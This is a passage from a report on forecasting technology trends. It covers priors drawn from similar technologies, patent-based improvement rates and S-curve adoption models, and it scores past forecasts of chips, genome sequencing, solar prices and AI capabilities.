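The most complex chip of 1975 had about 32,800 components. The forecast without a prior is too high by a factor of 1.5. With the lower volatility, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.9 using the hardware prior and 3.4 using the broad prior, which draws on all technologies. With the higher volatility, the broad prior's forecast is too low by a factor of about 31, because a noisier record gets less weight relative to the prior. The broad prior's lower-volatility forecast of 9,800 components is close only to the count for an ordinary memory chip, which had about 8,200.

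Even the hardware prior relies on hindsight, since those four cost records come from later decades. A forecaster in 1965 would have found long cost records mainly for products such as chemicals and metals, and the prior based on those products gives the worst forecast in the table.

Yet a prior based on the same chemicals and metals would have improved the solar forecast of 1980. Extending the first six prices gave $1.46 per watt for 1992, when the actual price was $9.09. Shrinking the slope toward those of chemicals and metals raises the forecast to about $6. Most of those records ended by 1972, so this prior was largely available in 1980. But a forecaster might well have chosen a hardware prior instead, because solar cells and transistors are both made of silicon, and that would have lowered the forecast from $1.46 to about $1.

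Silicon was a poor basis for comparing chips with solar panels because the two got cheaper in different ways. Chipmakers could shrink transistors and fit more of them on the same piece of silicon, but a solar panel needs area to collect sunlight. A forecaster should therefore look for technologies that get cheaper in the same way as the one being forecast. It is best to choose them before estimating the slope, since otherwise it is easy to pick a group that supports the forecast one already has.

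A forecaster can also weight earlier technologies by their similarity to the new one instead of choosing a single group. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026), a paper on forecasting technology adoption, suggests basing these weights on managers' opinions or machine learning.

The early data can help set such weights. Moore's slope is 22 standard deviations above the average for chemicals and metals, which is a strong reason to doubt that chips belong with them. A forecaster might allow for two groups, the 48 slower technologies and the five fast ones, and start with odds of 48 to 5 that a new technology is slow. With K at 0.24, Moore's points make it practically certain that chips belong to the fast group. Shrinking Moore's slope toward that group's average gives 38,000 components for 1975, very close to the actual number.

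This method is less reliable for solar panels. With the volatility of 0.08 measured in 1980, the early prices wrongly put solar in the fast group at odds of about 70 to 1. With a volatility of 0.15, they favour the slow group by about 2 to 1. Steady early data can therefore mislead a forecaster about both the volatility and which group of technologies to use for comparison.

### Predicting the rate from patents

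Researchers can use patents to estimate a technology's improvement rate without a cost record or a hand-picked group of technologies. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found that regressions on patent data were realistic enough for practical use. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, compared many possible predictors by repeatedly testing them on technologies left out of the fit.

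The most reliable predictor of a technology's improvement rate was centrality, a measure of how important a patent is in the network of patent citations. Technologies whose patents build on more central patents tend to improve faster. Triulzi and colleagues found that centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates.

That would make a considerably stronger prior. If 64% of the variance is explained, the remaining standard deviation is 60% of the original. For Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, s would fall from 0.154 to 0.092, the same as the spread among the four hardware technologies. With K at 0.24, the prior would count as almost seven years of data instead of less than two and a half. This assumes the method works as well for cost as it did for performance.

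In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee applied the method to nearly the whole US patent system. They sorted patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated that performance improved by an average of 19% a year. By their estimates, only 201 technologies (11%) improved faster than integrated chips, which improved by 36.5% a year. This supports starting from the assumption that a new technology will probably not improve as fast as Moore's law.

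A regression trained on only 30 technologies with measured performance predicted these rates, and nobody has checked most of them against an actual record. The patent estimate is weakest for very new technologies, where forecasters most want it, because these technologies have few patents and later inventors have had little time to cite them.

### A prior for the whole curve

Forecasting how widely a technology will spread requires an estimate of its maximum adoption as well as its growth rate, but early data provide almost no information about the maximum. Market researchers have long taken this information from similar products. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of adoption models, traces the approach to 1984 and notes that drug companies use clinical trial results as a prior for how quickly doctors will adopt a medicine.

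Wagenvoort developed a general version from the adoption histories of 120 technologies. It uses the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, the flexible S-curve that did best in the earlier tests, and fixes its shape at a value that suits the whole collection. The ceiling, growth rate, timing and noise level still vary by technology, and each has a prior.

The prior for the ceiling matters most when a technology is young. It is a skewed distribution that begins at the technology's present level and peaks at 36 times that level, with a median of about 60 times. The priors for growth and noise are very broad, so the data largely determine both. The forecast is the spread of future paths simulated from 10,000 combinations of the four values, drawn to favour those that fit both the priors and the data.

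Wagenvoort tested this by going back to earlier stages of each technology's growth. The raw intervals were too narrow, especially at the top, so the method stretches them. For a technology at 5% of its final level, a simulated value three times the median becomes about eight times the median, and one a third of the median becomes a little over a fifth of it. Stretching reduced the largest gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 30 percentage points to 14. The gap was almost the same when Wagenvoort left each technology out in turn while setting the amount of stretching.

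That check covers only the stretching. Wagenvoort chose the curve's fixed shape and tested the priors using all 120 technologies, so the backtest is not fully out of sample. The preferred curve has also changed as the data grew. In a seminar, Farmer described the growth of 47 technologies with the Gompertz curve, another kind of S-curve. With 120 technologies, Wagenvoort found that Gompertz forecasts were strongly biased downward.

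Forecast errors were larger when the prior for the ceiling and timing was vaguer, and smaller when it was adjusted to the technology's stage of growth. But a forecaster may not know that stage.

Forecasts from very early data can be years off even when the technology's final level is known. Wagenvoort gave the model each technology's final level and fitted the rest of the curve to data from before the technology reached 2.5% of that level. The forecasts of when the technology would reach half its final level were typically about eight years too late, compared with less than two years when the data went up to 10%.

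The method has had mixed results for energy. A forecast from 1974 would have put nuclear energy in 2024 at about 11,000 terawatt-hours, more than four times the actual figure, though the actual figure was within the forecast's 95% interval. A forecast for solar from 2010 would have been too low, and the actual 2024 figure was only just inside its interval.

Wagenvoort forecasts that solar panels will supply about 80 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, compared with 1.9 in 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 470. The later paper by Wagenvoort and colleagues has almost the same median but a much narrower interval, 18 to 290. Revising the method and data can therefore change the stated uncertainty considerably while hardly changing the central forecast.

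The solar forecast still depends heavily on the prior. The prior alone puts the median ceiling at about 60 times the present level. Fifty years of solar data lower that only to about 45 times, because solar growth still looks almost exponential. The central forecast therefore assumes that solar will resemble the mature technologies in the collection.

Data on energy demand could improve the upper end of the range. The world now consumes about 80 petawatt-hours of useful energy a year. If that grows 2% a year, it will reach about 134 petawatt-hours by 2050, less than a third of the thesis's upper limit for solar alone. Very cheap solar power might raise demand well above that trend, but a forecaster who considers a severalfold increase unlikely should give the top of the range less weight.

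## How to tell a reliable forecast from a lucky one

If 50 people publish trend lines and each line has a one in five chance of landing within a factor of two of the actual outcome, about ten will. People remember those ten and forget the rest. One in five is the low end of the estimates for Gordon Moore's chance of success in 1965. A forecaster's second prediction helps separate skill from luck, because chance alone would make only about two of the 50 right twice.

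Correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derived this from a formal model and found it consistent with two lab experiments and with data on professional forecasts. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this is because forecasters who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions. Suppose that 80 careful forecasters each predict an extreme outcome 5% of the time, 20 reckless ones each predict it half the time, and neither group has any skill at predicting it. When the outcome occurs, about 4 careful forecasters and 10 reckless ones will have predicted it.

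### Scoring whole collections of forecasts

Researchers can avoid this kind of selection by scoring every forecast in a collection. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compares predicted dates with actual ones. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge 1990s predictions about military technology in 2020. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) discusses Richard Albright's scoring of the forecasts in a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (IFENG, 2011) covers Japan's national surveys of experts.

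| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events, up to 10 years ahead | Event within 30% of the lead time | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | The same, 11 years or more ahead | The same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 20 to 30 years ahead | Demonstrated, on sale or in use by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
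| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | Good average rating from eight experts | About 45% |
| IFENG | Five surveys, 1970 to 1991 | At least partly realised | About 70% |
| IFENG | The same | Fully realised | 10–28% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from different definitions of success. Under the rule that gave 14%, a technology predicted to arrive in 20 years had to appear between 14 and 26 years after the forecast. Kott and Perconti also accepted technologies that had appeared earlier, and they excluded vague predictions.

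Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast, and only the method and the lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. A larger report by Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers, began with 2,279 forecasts and checked 1,055 of them. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), six of the eight methods beat random guessing, and extrapolating numeric trends did best. This is some support for trend lines over opinion, but forecasters can fit trends only to things that have been measured, so those forecasts may also have been easier. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was not convinced by Fye and colleagues' random-guess baseline.

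Forecasts about information technology did better in two of the collections. In Kott and Perconti's, average accuracy was 87% for sensing, computing and communication, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. In Albright's, about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in other fields. Albright suggested that steady trends in capability and cost were already visible in 1967. However, predicting that a kind of computer will exist is easier than predicting its clock speed, which forecasters got badly wrong.

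Few forecasters in these collections stated how confident they were, so the collections contain little evidence about error bars. Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90% to 95% of their 100 innovations to arrive by 2000, and about half that many did. Muehlhauser considers this extreme overconfidence, but acknowledges that it is unclear how far the book was meant as prediction.

Scoring only the predictions people made also leaves out the technologies they failed to predict. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked MIT's *Technology Review* lists of "breakthrough technologies" for both poor picks and missed technologies. Only four of the magazine's picks had sales above $10 billion, compared with eight technologies it had not picked.

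### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast can't be proven wrong if it is too vague. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't specify how accurate forecasts had to be to count as reliable. Luu, who scored the predictions of well-known futurists, found John Naisbitt's too vague to score. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was specific enough to check, and it was about 10 parts per million too high.

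A testable forecast needs a fixed measure, a date, an interval with a stated probability and a named source of data. Moore's 1965 forecast had a date but no rule for choosing the chip, so its error ranges from a factor of two to more than ten, depending on the chip. METR changed its tasks, which made its seven-month doubling harder to test. Farmer and Lafond gave a date and an interval for solar prices, but how far they missed still depends on which price series one uses. A named source can also end before the forecast date. NHGRI's data on sequencing costs stop in 2022, so nobody can use them to score a forecast for 2025.

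It also helps to record a simple baseline alongside the forecast, such as no change or last year's trend. Without one, readers can't tell whether an accurate forecast took skill or was easy to make.

### Scoring an interval

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) distinguishes two qualities of a probabilistic forecast. Calibration means that outcomes match the stated probabilities, so about 80% of outcomes fall inside 80% intervals. Sharpness means that the forecast is concentrated, so its intervals are narrow. A forecast should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, since an interval from zero to infinity always contains the outcome.

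Their interval score combines the two. For an interval from l to u that should miss with probability α, and an outcome x, the penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance by which x falls outside the interval).

Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, and each unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds 40 to the score. The rule is proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the interval they actually believe. Some plausible rules are improper. When Gneiting and Raftery tested scoring rules on 16,015 weather records, two improper ones gave better scores to forecasts with almost no stated uncertainty.

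The penalty can be calculated for two forecasts of the number of components on a chip in 1975, using natural logarithms so that equal ratios count equally. The fixed line through Moore's five points gave an interval from 21,000 to 197,000, and the random walk gave one from 2,700 to 950,000. The most complex chip had 32,800 components, which is inside both intervals, so each penalty is the width of the interval on the log scale. That width is ln(197,000/21,000), or 2.2, for the line and ln(950,000/2,700), or 5.9, for the random walk.

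The fixed line has the lower penalty, although its interval was probably far too narrow for what anyone knew in 1965. The same two methods, fitted to the six genome costs up to 2006, also gave intervals for the cost of a genome in 2015. The recorded cost of $1,245 was below both. The fixed line's interval ran from $43,000 to $445,000, a width of 2.3 in natural logs, and the outcome was ln(43,000/1,245), or 3.54, below it. Its penalty is 2.3 + 40 × 3.54, or 144. The random walk's interval ran from $12,100 to $3.2 million, and its penalty is lower, at 5.6 + 40 × 2.27, or about 97.

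| Outcome | Fixed line | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, 1975 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| Cost per genome, 2015 | 144 | 97 |
| Average | 73 | 51 |

The random walk does better on average, but two cases are too few to choose a method, and one miss dominates the result. The choice of measure also matters. If the 1975 outcome is taken as the 8,200 components of an ordinary memory chip, the fixed line's penalty for that year rises from 2.2 to 40.

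Reporting the parts of the score separately is useful. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for COVID-19 forecasts that combines several intervals and splits into width, a penalty for predicting too much and a penalty for predicting too little. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of cases. Someone who forecasts only milk prices will get better scores than someone who forecasts sequencing costs, whatever their skill.

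### How many successes it takes

Suppose a forecaster publishes 80% intervals, and a sceptic suspects that they contain the outcome only half the time. One outcome inside its interval favours the forecaster by only 1.6 to 1 (0.8/0.5), which is hardly any evidence. One outside favours the sceptic by 2.5 to 1 (0.5/0.2).

With independent tests, these factors multiply. Eight hits and two misses give

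1.6⁸ × 0.4² = 6.9,

or about 7 to 1 in the forecaster's favour. A reader who started out thinking the sceptic four times as likely to be right would now favour the forecaster by less than 2 to 1. Sixteen hits in 20 tests would give 47 to 1.

A perfect record can also be a bad sign, because it suggests that the intervals are wider than they need to be. Ten hits in ten tests favour the forecaster's claim over the sceptic's by 110 to 1, but they favour a true hit rate of 99% over the forecaster's claim by a further 8 to 1.

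These odds apply only to a forecaster chosen before the results are known. If 50 forecasters all have intervals that contain the true value half the time, about three of them will be right at least eight times in ten by chance. Picking those three after seeing the results brings back the selection problem.

Checking a forecast every year for ten years also gives far less evidence than ten independent tests, because a trend line with the wrong slope is wrong in the same direction every year. Under the random walk, for a trend fitted to five yearly changes, the errors five and ten years ahead have a correlation of 0.87, and those nine and ten years ahead have a correlation of 0.98. In the extreme case where either all ten checks hit or all ten miss, ten hits favour the forecaster by only 1.6 to 1, compared with 110 to 1 if the checks were independent.

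The AI capability index's record scores stayed close to the forecast at one release after another. These results are encouraging, but they aren't independent, partly because a record can't fall, so each one starts from the last. Together they are closer to one successful forecast than to five separate ones.

Each test of a ten-year forecast fitted to six yearly prices spans 15 years, so ten tests without overlap on a single technology would take 150 years. Forecasters therefore need to test many technologies. Farmer and Lafond's 53 series contain at most 35 ten-year forecasts that share no data. If those forecasts were independent, finding 28 of them inside their 80% intervals would favor a true coverage of 80% over one of 50% by about 850 to 1. They are not fully independent, because technologies share energy prices and business cycles, so the real evidence is weaker, but it is still much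 stronger than any famous success.

### The cases side by side

The next table lists the main forecasts from the earlier sections. The three hindcasts are forecasts that someone could have calculated at the time, and their 95% intervals extend by the stated factor either way. A dash means no clear count is available.

| Forecast | Points | Years covered | Lead time | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
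| Components per chip, Moore, 1965 | 5 | 6 | 10 years | None | Forecast 2 times too high |
| Components per chip, Moore, 1975 | – | 16 | 10 years | None | Slope about right, but growth slowed some five years early |
| Bases read per person per day, hindcast from 1999 | 4 | 13 | 13 years | Factor of 460 | Almost 5,000 times too low, outside |
| Cost per genome, hindcast from 2006 | 6 | 5 | 9 years | Factor of 16 | 158 times too high, outside |
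| Human genomes sequenced, Stephens and colleagues, 2015 | – | 10 | 10 years | 100 million to 2 billion | Very probably below the range |
| Solar price, hindcast from 1980 | 6 | 5 | 12 years | Factor of 6.8 | 6 times too low, just inside |
| Solar price, Farmer and Lafond, from 2013 | 34 | 33 | 12 years | Factor of 5.1 | 3.7 times too high, inside |
| Disk capacity, Kryder and Kim, 2009 | – | – | 11 years | None | 7 times too high |
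| Clock speed, Gelsinger, 2001 | – | 30 | 9 years | 20 to 30 gigahertz | At least 5 times too high |
| AI training compute, OpenAI's 2018 line extended | About 15 | 5 | 2.6 years | None | 260 times too high |
| MATH score, Hypermind, 2021 | About 2 | – | 10 months | Full distribution | 12.7% forecast, 50.3% actual, far in the tail |
| AI task length, Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 13 | 6 | 1.7 years | 5.5 to 12 hours, from the slope alone | 3.7 times too low, outside |
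| AI task length, logistic curve, Ge and colleagues, 2026 | 15 | Almost 7 | 1 year | None | About 8 times too low |
| AI capability index, Ho and colleagues, 2025 | – | – | 10 months | On the slope only | Within 2.4 points so far |

Longer records reduced forecast errors in Farmer and Lafond's test, which is much larger than the set of cases discussed here. Moore's five data points gave a better forecast than Gelsinger's thirty years of processor data, but that doesn't show that short records are as good as long ones. This report chose its cases because they are well known or instructive, and they differ in lead time and volatility.

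### What each check would have caught

A prediction interval would have shown at once that the 2018 line for AI training compute was unreliable, and that METR's seven-month line could easily miss by a factor of four. But it would not have shown that sequencing costs would fall or that clock speed would stop growing, because neither early record contained a similar break in trend. The random walk's interval was also wide enough to discourage people from relying on Moore's forecast. Too much caution can do harm as well. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries have been too pessimistic, which can misguide infrastructure planning.

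Priors would have helped some of these forecasts and hurt others. The one based on chemicals and metals would have improved the early solar forecast but ruined Moore's. For genome sequencing, a prior based on slower technologies would have raised a forecast that was already far too high. Using the volatility from Farmer and Lafond's relation would have lowered the bottom of the 2015 interval only to about $6,000, well above the actual cost.

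A prior may work better if experts judge the technology's design instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much customisation they need. The method then uses the cost trends of similar technologies. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is promising, but the check covered only three technologies, and wide ranges overlap easily.

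Fitting several curves would have helped most with AI task length, where a logistic curve and an exponential both fitted the past data but soon diverged. Cost forecasts have the same problem: *The structure of technological learning* (2026) found that, for equipment that makes hydrogen from water, equally defensible models gave materially different projections even with the same assumed learning rate. However, no smooth curve through the six early sequencing costs would have predicted the switch to new machines. Fitting several curves would also have cast doubt on Moore's forecast, because an S-curve levelling off at a few thousand components would have fitted his five points about as well as the straight line.

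Before publishing a forecast, a forecaster can run a small test by fitting the trend without the latest points and checking how well it predicts them. The AI compute trend fails badly, since the growth rate up to 2015 predicts about 2 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, roughly 800 times less than AlphaGo Zero used. Moore's trend passes, since its first three points predict 76 components for 1965 and the actual count was 58. But the test would have misled someone forecasting sequencing costs. The first four costs predict $6.2 million for October 2006, and the actual cost was $10.5 million, so a forecaster would have concluded that the decline was slowing just before it sped up enormously. The test also requires enough data to hold some out. METR's four-month line rested on about a year of data, and anyone who insisted on this test might have rejected a forecast that came within 20%.

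Dropping the first or last point is quicker still, and it shows whether a single measurement controls the forecast. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of March 2026 would have failed this check, since it depended heavily on one noisy estimate of AI task length. Moore's forecast passes, because the fitted line gives 68,000 components without the 1959 transistor and 83,000 without the 1965 chip, compared with 64,000 for all five points. Yet his forecast is sensitive to the date of the first transistor, which dropping points doesn't reveal. The sequencing forecast also passes, although it was badly wrong. It stays at about $197,000 without the first cost and falls to $110,000 without the last. The log-odds line for Humanity's Last Exam was almost exactly right, but the check would have rejected it because it was fitted to two scores, and dropping either one leaves too few to fit a line.

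Looking for a known limit would have flagged several forecasts that the statistical checks passed or could not test, including those for clock speed and disk capacity. It would have missed the slowdown in solar prices after 1980, which involved no such limit, and wrongly discouraged forecasts of continued growth in flash memory and transistor counts. Knowing the mechanism behind a trend can at least help show whether a forecast is likely to be too high or too low, as knowledge of the new sequencing machines would have done in 2006.
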